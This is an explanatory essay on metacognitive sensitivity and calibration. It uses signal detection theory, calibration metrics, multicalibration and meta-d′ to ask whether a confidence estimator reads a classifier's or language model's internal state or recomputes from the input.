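# Metacognitive Sensitivity, Calibration and Whether a Monitor Tracks Internal States

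## What a monitor's confidence could be based on

Metacognition is the monitoring of one's own cognitive processes. Its most easily measured form is confidence. Someone answers a question and then rates how likely the answer is to be right. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well the confidence separates correct answers from errors. Psychologists study both in people, and engineers study both in neural networks that output a confidence with each answer. Neither property shows whether the confidence came from the process that produced the answer or from a separate evaluation of the same question, so telling these apart takes further evidence.

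Suppose a neural network trained to tell wolves from dogs receives a photograph and answers "wolf". The network also has a confidence head, a trained part that estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and for this photograph the head outputs 0.9. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) describes a real system of this kind, ConfidNet, an auxiliary network that outputs one number per image as the confidence in an already trained classifier's prediction. What did the head compute the 0.9 from?

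The decider is the process that takes an input and gives an answer, here the classifier. The monitor is the process that outputs a confidence in that answer, here the confidence head. The same terms apply to a person who names the animal and then rates how sure they are, though it is much less obvious in a person whether the two are separate mechanisms.

### Three ways to arrive at 0.9

A reading monitor's confidence depends on the decider's internal state. The classifier gives each class a score, and the margin between the wolf and dog scores determines the answer. If the head receives that margin, and answers with margins of this size have been correct nine times in ten, then its 0.9 carries information about what happened inside the classifier on this occasion. The simplest confidence score for a classifier is the probability it assigns to its top class, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine*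 (2026), a study of confident mistakes by image classifiers, still treats that score as the standard baseline for predicting failures. Monitors vary in how much of the internal state they read. The same paper points out that a score computed only from the final class scores cannot register differences in the network's earlier features that don't affect those scores.

A recomputing monitor evaluates the input itself and compares its result with the decider's answer. It outputs 0.9 because the decider answered "wolf" and the monitor's own evaluation is that the photograph very probably shows a wolf. If the decider had answered "dog", the monitor would have output about 0.1. The monitor needs only the photograph and the decider's answer, so a second classifier or a human colleague could fill the role.

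A difficulty monitor bases its confidence only on how hard similar inputs usually are for the classifier. For example, if a photograph is sharp and well lit, the animal fills the frame, and the classifier gets nine in ten such photographs right, the monitor would output 0.9 whether the classifier answered "wolf" or "dog".

A monitor can judge a system's reliability fairly well without access to its internals. *Learning a metacognition for object perception* (2020) introduced MetaGen, a program that learns how far to trust a trained vision system from the system's labels alone, without being told which are right. The input might be the noisy labels that the vision system gives to ten frames of a video of a person riding a motorcycle. From these labels and prior assumptions about what states of the world are possible, MetaGen builds a statistical description of the system's performance. It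 combines features of the difficulty monitor, which has a general record of what the system gets wrong, and the recomputing monitor, which makes its own estimate of what is in the scene.

People may do the same more often than they realise. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people explain their own behaviour from general theories of what causes what, without observing the processes concerned, and that these explanations will sometimes be accurate anyway. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, quote this passage as a warning about introspective reports, but they also offer a more hopeful proposal. They suggest that the brain estimates how reliable its current representation is and combines that estimate, by something like Bayes' rule, with learned expectations about how reliable such representations tend to be. The result is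 the uncertainty a person experiences and reports. In the present terms, the current estimate belongs to a reading monitor and the learned expectations to a difficulty monitor, so a single rating could depend on both. Peters and Azimi Asrari cite earlier work on peripheral vision in which simple errors in the learned expectations could explain a mismatch between how well people performed and how sure they were.

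### Signal detection theory

Comparing the monitors exactly requires a model of the decider, and research on confidence mostly uses signal detection theory. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) sets out the standard version. Each stimulus belongs to class A or class B, here dogs or wolves. Each time a stimulus appears, the decider gets a single value x of the decision variable X_act, which measures the evidence for B over A. Internal noise makes this value vary between occasions, so each class produces a bell-shaped (normal, or Gaussian) distribution of values. Measured in units of the noise, both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the distance between their means is d′ (pronounced "d prime"). If zero is the midpoint between the means, dogs have a mean of −d′/2 and wolves a mean of +d′/2.

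The decider answers "wolf" when x exceeds a threshold, the criterion c, and "dog" otherwise. With equal numbers of dogs and wolves, the midpoint is the criterion that gives the most correct answers. The proportion correct is then Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is about 84% for d′ = 2. If the classes are unequal, the best criterion shifts to ln[p(A)/p(B)]/d′. With three dogs to every wolf and d′ = 2, it is about 0.55, so the decider needs stronger evidence to answer "wolf".

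The theory is attractive because it separates ability from caution. With d′ = 2 and the criterion at the midpoint, the decider answers "wolf" to 84% of wolves (hits) and 16% of dogs (false alarms). Raising the criterion to 0.5 lowers these figures to 69% and 7%. The decider has become more cautious, but the distance between the two distributions hasn't changed, and d′ computed from either pair of figures is 2.

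The model also yields a confidence. At a given x, the evidence favours wolf over dog by a ratio of e^(d′x) to 1. With equal classes and the criterion at the midpoint, the probability that the answer is right is therefore

1 / (1 + e^(−d′|x|)).

With d′ = 2, a decision variable 0.1 units from the criterion gives a 0.55 probability of being correct, while one 1.1 units away gives 0.90. The head's 0.9 could therefore come from this distance, |x|. A head that used |x| would be a reading monitor, because |x| is a fact about the decider's state.

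### Was it a wolf, and was the answer right?

Whether a stimulus was A or B is a type-1 question, and whether the observer's answer was right is a type-2 question. Maniscalco and colleagues describe type-1 judgments as judgments about the world and type-2 judgments as judgments about the observer's own processing. The same statistics apply to both, but in a type-2 analysis, as *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* explains, the thing to detect is whether the observer answered correctly on each trial. High confidence after a correct answer is a type-2 hit, and high confidence after an error is a type-2 false alarm. Type-2 sensitivity, another name for metacognitive sensitivity, is the ability to produce many type-2 hits with few type-2 false alarms. Meta-d′, a commonly used measure in this field, expresses it in the units of d′.

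Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012) warn in *Metacognition* that a monitor can answer a type-2 question well without examining the decider. They distinguish the order of a behaviour from the level of the representation behind it. A confidence rating is second-order behaviour because it concerns an earlier response, but it can rest entirely on information about the stimulus, with no representation of the decision anywhere in the system. They write that whether a given rating rests on a representation of the decision is an empirical question, and that the answer may differ from case to case.

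A calculation with the model shows how little the usefulness of a rating reveals. Let half the photographs be clear, with d′ = 3, and half murky, with d′ = 1. The decider gets 93% of the clear ones right and 69% of the murky ones. Each monitor has only two ratings, high and low:

- The reading monitor gives "high" when the decision variable is more than one unit from the criterion.
- The recomputing monitor evaluates the photograph with the same d′ as the decider but with independent noise of its own, and gives "high" when it arrives at the same answer.
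- The difficulty monitor gives "high" to every clear photograph and "low" to every murky one.

| Monitor | "High" after correct answers | "High" after errors | Accuracy when "high" | Accuracy when "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 62% | 19% | 93% | 67% |
| Recomputing | 83% | 27% | 93% | 50% |
| Difficulty | 57% | 18% | 93% | 69% |

With any of the three monitors, 93% of the high-confidence answers are right, so someone who acted only on those answers could not tell from that figure which monitor they had. The recomputing monitor is arguably the most useful, because at that accuracy it gives "high" to 72% of all answers, against 54% for the reading monitor and 50% for the difficulty monitor. It does better because it adds a second, independent evaluation of the photograph, whereas this reading monitor has only the evidence that the decider has already used. Independence is a generous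 assumption, however. If a dog in the snow looks like a wolf to any classifier, the decider and the monitor will go wrong together and much of the advantage disappears. The reading monitor would also improve if it took account of how clear the photograph was. Changes like these could put the three in almost any order, so a monitor's rank is weak evidence of which kind it is.

### Monitoring in theories of consciousness

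The kind of monitor matters a good deal for higher-order theories of consciousness, though it may not matter much to an engineer who wants to catch errors. These theories start from the observation that perception can occur without awareness. In blindsight, people with damage to the primary visual cortex can often guess correctly what is in a part of the visual field where they say they see nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, the theories hold that a conscious state differs from an unconscious one because a further representation of the state makes its subject in some way aware of being in it. Proponents add that this awareness must normally arise without conscious inference. For example, a person may correctly infer in a psychiatrist's office that they have a certain desire, but the desire may still not feel like a conscious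 one.

A recomputing monitor represents the photograph, and a difficulty monitor represents a class of photographs. Only a reading monitor has a state that depends on the decider's state, so it is the only one of the three that could have the representation these theories require. That dependence alone is not enough, however. David Rosenthal, who developed the best-known version of the theory, holds that consciousness and metacognition have little in common beyond a higher-order capacity. Fleming and colleagues report the example of someone with a name on the tip of their tongue, who knows that the memory is there but is not aware of it. Confidence and awareness can also separate in a formal model. *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space* (Fleming, 2020) treats a report of awareness as an inference about whether a perceptual model has any content. In its simulations, confidence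 about which stimulus appeared still varies on trials where the model would probably report having seen nothing.

Some proposals for building such a system closely resemble the classifier with its confidence head. Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, sketch a design in which separate higher-order networks each take the activations of one layer of a perceptual network and output the probability that the layer's representation is accurate. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI*, a 2025 study of artificial agents, uses the same family of theories to predict that removing the component that re-represents an agent's internal state will damage the agent's type-2 performance but not its type-1 performance.

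Assessments of existing AI systems also consider monitoring. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) list "indicator properties" drawn from several neuroscientific theories, including higher-order theories. Simon and Long (2023) explain in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* that using the list doesn't require choosing between the theories, and that the more indicators a system has, the more confident one can be that it is conscious. The method assumes that the right computations would suffice for consciousness. One indicator, HOT-3, requires an agent with a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, and a strong disposition to update those beliefs in line with metacognitive monitoring. Butlin, Long and colleagues published a further article on indicators in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, which Astral Codex Ten's *The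 New AI Consciousness Paper* called "a rare bright spot".

One attempt to test for HOT-3 shows why we need to know what kind of monitor a system has before we can say it meets the criterion. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly two competing answers were present in a language model's internal activations, for example Paris and New York as the capital of France. They then showed the model labelled examples and had it predict which answer was dominant. The models often did well above chance. But the researchers had also found that the prompt's wording shifts the balance between the answers, for instance when it attributes the false claim to an encyclopedia rather than an anonymous Reddit post. So a model could predict its internal state by evaluating the text afresh,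 as a recomputing monitor would. The researchers therefore added a causal check to the prediction task, and the case that a model monitors its internal states has to rest mainly on evidence of that kind.

Suppose the photograph and the answer stay the same and only the decision variable X_act changes, so that the classifier answers "wolf" by a wide margin on one occasion and by a narrow margin on another. A reading monitor's confidence changes with X_act. A recomputing monitor works from the same photograph and answer both times, so its confidence may fluctuate with its own noise but will not follow X_act. A difficulty monitor's confidence does not change. In people, noise makes X_act vary, though nobody can observe this variation directly. A classifier without noise computes the same scores for the same photograph every time, so an experimenter has to intervene to change its internal state.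 Most of the available data come from neither arrangement. They consist of stimuli, answers and confidence ratings, so the question is which observations a reading monitor would produce that a recomputing monitor and a difficulty monitor would not.

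## Calibration, and how a monitor can achieve it without internal access

Suppose a confidence head outputs 0.9 for a thousand photographs, and the classifier classifies 900 of them correctly. The head is well calibrated on these photographs, but it could achieve this without any information about what happened inside the classifier. A monitor that does read the decider's internal state can still be badly calibrated.

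### Measuring calibration

A monitor is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence s that it outputs,

P(answer correct | confidence = s) = s.

Calibration is a condition on groups of answers. If a calibrated monitor gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, about 60 of them should be right, but the chance of being right can differ from answer to answer. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could contain one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The paper also quotes several textbooks and papers that wrongly describe a calibrated confidence as the true probability for the individual case.

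To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share correct in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. A perfectly calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Fleming and Lau (2014) report in *How to measure metacognition* that people are typically overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

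ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of why language models overstate their confidence, uses ten bins of equal width. The choice of bins matters because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, so the ECE can be zero even if the monitor is not perfectly calibrated.

The Brier score does not need bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so lower scores are better. In 1973 Murphy showed that it splits into three parts:

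Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Write ō for the overall share of correct answers, and o_k for the share correct among the n_k answers that received confidence f_k. Then:

- Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō). It depends only on the decider's accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right.
- Resolution is Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)², the variance of the correct rate across confidence levels.
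- Calibration error is Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − o_k)². It resembles the ECE but squares the gaps.

Resolution is easy to confuse with the spread of the ratings, and Fleming and Lau's wording conflates them. In their example, a person gets 60% of general knowledge questions right and rates every correct answer 90% and every error 80%. Fleming and Lau remark that more diverse ratings would raise the resolution. By the definition above, resolution is already at its maximum of 0.24, because answers rated 90% are always right and answers rated 80% are always wrong. But the calibration error is 0.262, nearly all of it from the 80% ratings on wrong answers.

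### Easy and hard trials

Consider 1,000 trials, half of them easy and half hard. The decider gets 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, or 75% overall, so the uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Here are three monitors that have no access to the decider:

| Monitor | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | ECE | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
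| Constant | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Difficulty | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.1475 |
| Overconfident difficulty | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.0208 | 0.04 | 0.1683 |

The constant monitor is perfectly calibrated, and building it requires knowing only the decider's overall accuracy. It can't separate good answers from bad ones, so its resolution is zero. The difficulty monitor is also perfectly calibrated, but building it requires telling easy trials from hard ones and knowing the decider's past accuracy on each kind.

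The overconfident difficulty monitor has a better Brier score than the constant monitor, although its calibration is worse. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the term grouping loss for the loss that comes from giving the same confidence to answers with different chances of being right. The constant monitor's grouping loss is 0.04, exactly the resolution it lacks. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same measure to language models, where errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a confidence level.

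### Reading the decider on a distorted scale

A monitor can take its confidence entirely from the decider's internal state and still be overconfident. In the signal detection model with d′ = 2, the correct confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2|x|)). Suppose a monitor receives the distance |x| but counts the evidence twice, so it outputs 1/(1 + e^(−4|x|)). This is too high at every distance above zero. At a distance of 0.5 the monitor outputs 0.88 when the correct figure is 0.73, and at 1.1 it outputs 0.99 when the correct figure is 0.90. Its average confidence is about 92%, while the decider's accuracy is 84%.

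Temperature scaling fixes this. The method converts each confidence p to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], divides by a constant T and converts back. An engineer picks T using answers already marked right or wrong. In this case T = 2 recovers the true probabilities exactly. The mapping is strictly increasing, so it doesn't change the order of the answers. The original confidences therefore already ranked the answers by their true probabilities, and only the scale was wrong. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe an extreme case in which a system rates every correct answer 100% and every error 99%. The system separates them perfectly but is massively overconfident about its errors.

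A single constant isn't always enough to calibrate a model's confidence. Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, factual questions and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 99. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.568. Temperature scaling reduced this only to 0.302, while Platt scaling, which can also add a constant to the log-odds, reduced it to 0.008. This is probably because temperature scaling only divides the log-odds by a positive constant, so a confidence of 0.8 can fall towards 0.5 but never below it, even if most answers with that confidence are wrong.

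Other ways of improving calibration can make a monitor less informative. Zhao and colleagues also altered ten components inside the model that inflate its stated confidence. Replacing the components' activity with a fixed average gave an ECE of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment, which removed half of an average "overconfidence" signal, gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. The model had answered before either change took effect, so the Brier score's uncertainty term was the same in both cases. The fixed average therefore probably removed some differences between ratings that carried information about which answers were right.

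The same separation appears when the two signals come from one model. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, 7,227 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and it answered 75.5% correctly. They recorded the model's stated confidence, which it chose from ten classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. They used the AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

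Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.74, while token log-probabilities had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.76. Stated confidence was clearly better calibrated, but the difference in AUROC is too small to support much of a conclusion. The model picked its answer from the token probabilities, so they should have been the better calibrated signal if calibration indicated closeness to the process that chose the answer. A monitor that output 0.755 for every question would have had a lower ECE than both signals, with an AUROC of only 0.5. An AUROC in the mid-0.70s is not a sign of internal access either, since the difficulty monitor in the table above would score about 0.77.

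### From calibration to access

The inference from good calibration to internal access can be set out as an argument:

1. The monitor's confidence matches the rate at which the decider is right.
2. Whether the decider is right on a given trial depends on its internal state on that trial.
3. A monitor can match the rate of an outcome only if it has information about what determines the outcome on each trial.
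4. So the monitor has information about the decider's internal state.

We can grant premise 1, since it only describes a well-calibrated monitor. Premise 2 is true in the signal detection model. Premise 3 is false. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that predicts the weather in two cities for ten winter days a year ahead. It gives an 80% chance of rain for every day in one city and 20% for every day in the other. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The algorithm needed only the two cities' rates of rain to make perfectly calibrated forecasts, and it had no way to tell the wet days from the dry ones within either city.

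A monitor can get its rates the same way, from a record of the decider's past successes and failures. Anyone with such a record can calibrate any signal by replacing each of its values with the share of answers that were correct at that value. Applying this procedure to random numbers produces the constant monitor.

Good calibration and good resolution together still don't establish that a monitor has internal access. Resolution measures how informative a monitor's confidence is about correctness, and a monitor can learn about correctness from the input as well as from the decider. In the wolves and dogs example, if the reading, recomputing and difficulty monitors each replace "high" and "low" with the actual accuracy of those ratings, all three become perfectly calibrated. The reading monitor's resolution is then 0.017, barely above the difficulty monitor's 0.015, and the recomputing monitor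 again does best, at 0.037.

### Calibration within groups of internal states

A better reply is to strengthen the test. The constant monitor passes because its errors on easy trials cancel its errors on hard ones, so we could require calibration within groups of trials, and define the groups by the decider's internal state:

P(answer correct | confidence = s, internal state in group g) = s, for every s and every g.

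This is an application of multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced as a standard of fairness. One of their concerns was a lender that gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole, but they penalise the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated, within some tolerance, on every group in a specified collection, and the groups may overlap.

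The difficulty monitor fails this stronger test. Suppose the decider follows the signal detection model on the easy trials, with a d′ of about 3.3, which gives 95% accuracy. The difficulty monitor outputs 0.95 on every easy trial. But on the quarter or so of these trials where the decision variable lands within one unit of the criterion, the decider is right only 82% of the time, and on the rest it is right more than 99% of the time.

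If a monitor passes, its confidence must vary with the decider's state wherever accuracy does. Once we know the confidence, we learn nothing more about whether the answer is right by finding out which group the state belongs to. This is a substantial finding about a monitor, and ordinary calibration does not establish anything comparable.

A predictor can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident about some answers and underconfident about others. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) scored answers by Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started with a predictor already calibrated within topics. On computer security questions where it gave a confidence of 70–80%, its mean confidence was 76.1% and its accuracy was 74.7%. But when the written reasoning had considered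 several plausible answers, only 50.0% of the answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the others. The sample is small (53 answers in the more accurate group and, from the percentages, about 34 in the other), but adding groups based on the reasoning to the topic groups also cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% across four sets of questions.

Another language model assigned these groups by reading the reasoning and answering questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty. Any outside observer with the text could do the same, so these are not quite groups of internal states. Fedorova and colleagues say that their method does not assume that the written reasoning is faithful to the model's internal computation.

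Their algorithm achieves multicalibration by finding the combination of group and confidence level where a correction would help most, replacing the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeating. If an engineer ran this procedure on groups defined by a classifier's internal margin, the corrected monitor would need the margin as an input. The engineer would have built a reading monitor, and the calibration test would add nothing to what was already clear from its design.

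If we don't know how the monitor works, passing the test still doesn't establish that it has access to the decider's internal state, because its confidence can vary with that state without coming from it. For a classifier without noise, any group defined by its internal state is also a group of photographs, which a monitor could in principle pick out from the photographs alone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a predictor which outputs the true probability for every individual is multicalibrated for any collection of groups. Such a predictor would pass the test without any connection to the classifier.

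A predictor that is far from perfect may still be calibrated across many groups. In *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) consider networks that minimise average squared error, with no instruction about groups. They prove that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, the best network of a given size is approximately multicalibrated for every group that a sufficiently smaller network can identify. If the large network were miscalibrated on such a group, attaching the smaller network to it would allow a correction that noticeably reduced the error. Since the average squared error lies between 0 and 1, growing the network can produce only so many noticeable reductions, so at most sizes no such correction remains.

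In our case, the inputs would be photographs and the outcomes would be whether the classifier was right. A network can compute the classifier's margin from a photograph, so a separate network, considerably larger than the classifier, could be calibrated within groups defined by the margin without receiving the margin. The theorem concerns the best networks of each size, and Błasiok and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that ordinary training finds them. Still, it is enough to establish that passing the test doesn't prove a monitor has internal access.

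The test is more informative when the decider is noisy, because no monitor can infer the noise from the stimulus. A recomputing monitor that cannot identify the photograph with certainty will be underconfident when the decider's margin happened to be wide and overconfident when it was narrow. But a monitor that could identify every photograph with certainty would output 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each error, and so would pass in every group. Passing is therefore evidence of access only to the extent that we can rule out other sources of the answers. Experimenters cannot form the groups for human subjects, because they cannot observe the decision variable.

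Failing the test doesn't show that a monitor lacks access, either. Perez-Lebel and colleagues examined 15 image classifiers, using each one's probability for its top class, a number taken directly from the decider, as the confidence. They tested the classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of familiar objects, and divided the images at each confidence level by the activity in the network's second-to-last layer. After recalibration, a classifier named ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated overall but strongly overconfident in one region of its internal states and underconfident in another. They found little or none of this on ordinary photographs like those in its training set. The top-class probability is computed from the decider's final scores and omits any other information in the earlier layer about how unusual an image is, so a monitor that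 uses it fails a test based on that layer despite having access to the decider.

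## Type-2 ROC curves, meta-d' and metacognitive efficiency

Type-2 sensitivity depends only on how a monitor's confidences rank the answers, so a distorted confidence scale does not affect it. Signal detection theory provides a benchmark for type-2 sensitivity, but not for calibration. It predicts how well a monitor would separate correct answers from errors if it read the decision variable without loss. Meta-d′ compares a monitor with that benchmark, so it is the most natural candidate for a measure of internal access.

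### The type-2 table and the ROC curve

Suppose a noisy classifier labels 1,000 photographs, half of wolves and half of dogs, all equally hard. Its d′ is 2 and its criterion is at the midpoint, so it gets 841 right. An ideal monitor reads the distance |x| between the decision variable and the criterion, and gives "high" when the distance is more than 1. The type-2 table sorts the answers by confidence and correctness:

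| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 500 | 23 |
| Low confidence | 341 | 136 |

The type-2 hit rate is 500 out of 841, or 59%, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is 23 out of 159, or 14%.

A rating scale with more levels gives more pairs of rates. *How to measure metacognition* explains that with ratings from 1 to 4, a researcher first counts 2, 3 and 4 as "high", then only 3 and 4, then only 4. If the thresholds between the ratings lie at distances of 0.25, 1 and 2, the hit rates are 92%, 59% and 19%, and the false-alarm rates are 67%, 14% and 1%. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives the type-2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under it, AUROC2, is the AUROC of confidence as a signal of correctness. It is 0.5 when confidence does not separate correct from incorrect responses and 1 when it separates them perfectly.

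For the ideal monitor we can calculate the whole curve. With the criterion at the midpoint and a threshold at distance t,

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − t) / Φ(d′/2),

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − t) / Φ(−d′/2).

Barrett, Dienes and Seth (2013), in *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models*, derive more general formulas that allow for a biased decider and for different confidence thresholds after each answer. For d′ = 2, the area under the curve is

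AUROC2 = ∫ φ(t + 1) Φ(1 − t) dt / [Φ(1) Φ(−1)] = 0.1067 / 0.1335 ≈ 0.80,

where φ is the normal density and the integral runs from zero to infinity. It adds up, over every distance t, the chance that a wrong answer lies at t and a correct one lies further out. No monitor that works from the decision variable alone can do better than 0.80 for this classifier.

The highest AUROC2 that a monitor can reach rises with the decider's ability. An ideal monitor reaches 0.66 when d′ = 1 and 0.90 when d′ = 3. An AUROC2 of 0.73 would be about as good as possible with d′ = 1.5 but mediocre with d′ = 3. So a person with a higher AUROC2 than someone else may simply be better at telling wolves from dogs.

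The decider's bias also affects the best type-2 curve a monitor can achieve. Barrett and colleagues plotted this curve for d′ = 1 at different criteria. With the criterion midway between the two distributions, it lay clearly below the ordinary type-1 curve, which has an area of 0.76. When the decider was extremely reluctant to give one of the two answers, the two curves almost coincided, so an equally ideal monitor looked considerably better only because the decider's criterion had changed.

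### Correlations and type-2 d′

Before researchers took up these methods, they mostly used correlations such as phi and gamma. Phi is the ordinary Pearson correlation between accuracy, coded 0 or 1, and confidence. Gamma is based on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer with different confidence ratings. It is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong answer does. The psychologist Thomas Nelson recommended gamma in 1984, and a later survey cited by Barrett and colleagues found that half of 64 articles on metacognition from 2000 to 2008 had followed his advice.

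Both correlations mix sensitivity with metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low ratings. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case of someone who rates every answer "low" out of shyness. The ratings then have no correlation with accuracy, even if the person can tell which answers are right. Smaller differences in bias also affect the correlations, as the table below shows. The ideal monitor reads the same classifier (d′ = 2) each time, and only its threshold for "high" changes.

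| Distance needed for "high" | Type-2 hits | Type-2 false alarms | Phi | Gamma | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 92% | 67% | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 59% | 14% | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.50 |

A reluctant rater scores higher than a generous one on gamma and lower on phi, even though the monitor has the same information in all three rows.

The last column, type-2 d′, applies the usual correction for bias. Ordinary d′ equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ, and it stays the same when the decider becomes more cautious. Type-2 d′ puts the type-2 rates into the same formula. The correction fails because the formula assumes that the monitor's evidence is normally distributed on both correct and wrong trials, with equal variance. Galvin and colleagues showed in 2003 that this assumption cannot hold if the decider itself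 fits the standard model.

The example shows why. When the photograph shows a wolf, the decision variable is normally distributed around +1, and the criterion at zero cuts this distribution in two. Correct answers come from the larger piece, a bell curve with its left tail cut off. Errors come from that tail, which is highest at the criterion and falls away from there. Neither piece is normal, and distances from the criterion have a standard deviation of 0.79 on correct trials and 0.45 on wrong ones.

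Barrett and colleagues examined how type-2 d′ changes with the thresholds when d′ = 1. With an unbiased decider, type-2 d′ was highest when the monitor almost never reported high confidence. Other thresholds made it negative, or greater than d′. Even when they excluded all hit and false-alarm rates below 5% or above 95%, type-2 d′ could be 0.40 with one set of thresholds and 0.95 with another.

AUROC2 makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and in theory a tendency towards high or low ratings doesn't affect it. In practice this is true only if the rating scale is fine enough. The ideal monitor's true AUROC2 is 0.80, but joining the three points from the four-level scale with straight lines gives 0.77. With only two ratings, the area is 0.63, 0.73 or 0.59, depending on which row of the table supplies the single point.

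### Fitting meta-d′

Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to remove the influence of the decider's ability and bias. They used the exact shape that the standard model gives the type-2 distributions, which aren't normal. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal monitor would need to produce the observed type-2 sensitivity. The fit has four steps.

1. Estimate d′ and the criterion c from the decider's answers alone. If "wolf" is the answer to 84% of wolves and 16% of dogs, then d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 2, and c = −½[z(0.84) + z(0.16)] = 0.
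2. Choose a candidate value D. Place its criterion at k = D × c/d′, so that the decider's bias stays the same relative to its sensitivity. For "wolf" answers and a confidence threshold τ above k, an ideal monitor would have a hit rate of Φ(D/2 − τ)/Φ(D/2 − k) and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−D/2 − τ)/Φ(−D/2 − k). Similar formulas cover "dog" answers. Moving τ traces out the type-2 curve for this D.
3. Repeat for other values of D, and keep the one whose curve lies closest to the observed ratings. That value is meta-d′.
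4. Divide by d′. The result is the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

Suppose the classifier's monitor is no longer ideal and gives "high" to 66% of correct answers and 33% of wrong ones, in the same proportions for wolves and dogs. At that false-alarm rate, an ideal monitor would have a hit rate of 57% if D were 1, 66% if D were 1.4 and 77% if D were 2. The actual hit rate is 66%, so meta-d′ is 1.4 and the M-ratio is 1.4/2 = 0.7. *How to measure metacognition* interprets an M-ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence available for the decision.

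The example needed only one pair of rates because it is symmetrical. Barrett and colleagues point out that when the decider is biased, the overall hit and false-alarm rates do not determine a single D, so the fit has to treat the two answers separately. On a two-level scale, this gives four observed rates but only three quantities to adjust (D and one confidence threshold for each answer), so an exact match is usually impossible. Maniscalco and Lau minimised the sum of the squared errors. Barrett and colleagues found the best D for each answer and averaged the two, weighted by how often the decider gave each answer.

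If a monitor reads the decision variable without loss, meta-d′ equals d′ at any level of ability and with any thresholds. Barrett and colleagues also simulated non-ideal monitors. Meta-d′ was below d′ when the monitor's evidence was a decayed copy of the decider's. It was above d′ when further evidence arrived after the decision, which is one way to get an M-ratio greater than 1. In both cases, meta-d′ changed only slightly as the thresholds changed. However, it became unstable when any of the rates involved came close to 0 or 1, and they recommend using it only when all of them lie between 5% and 95%.

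A ratio below 1 doesn't identify the cause. The monitor may have received noisy evidence, or it may have received perfect evidence and applied a confidence threshold that varied from trial to trial. *How to measure metacognition* notes that meta-d′ falls in the same way in both cases.

### How the measures perform on human data

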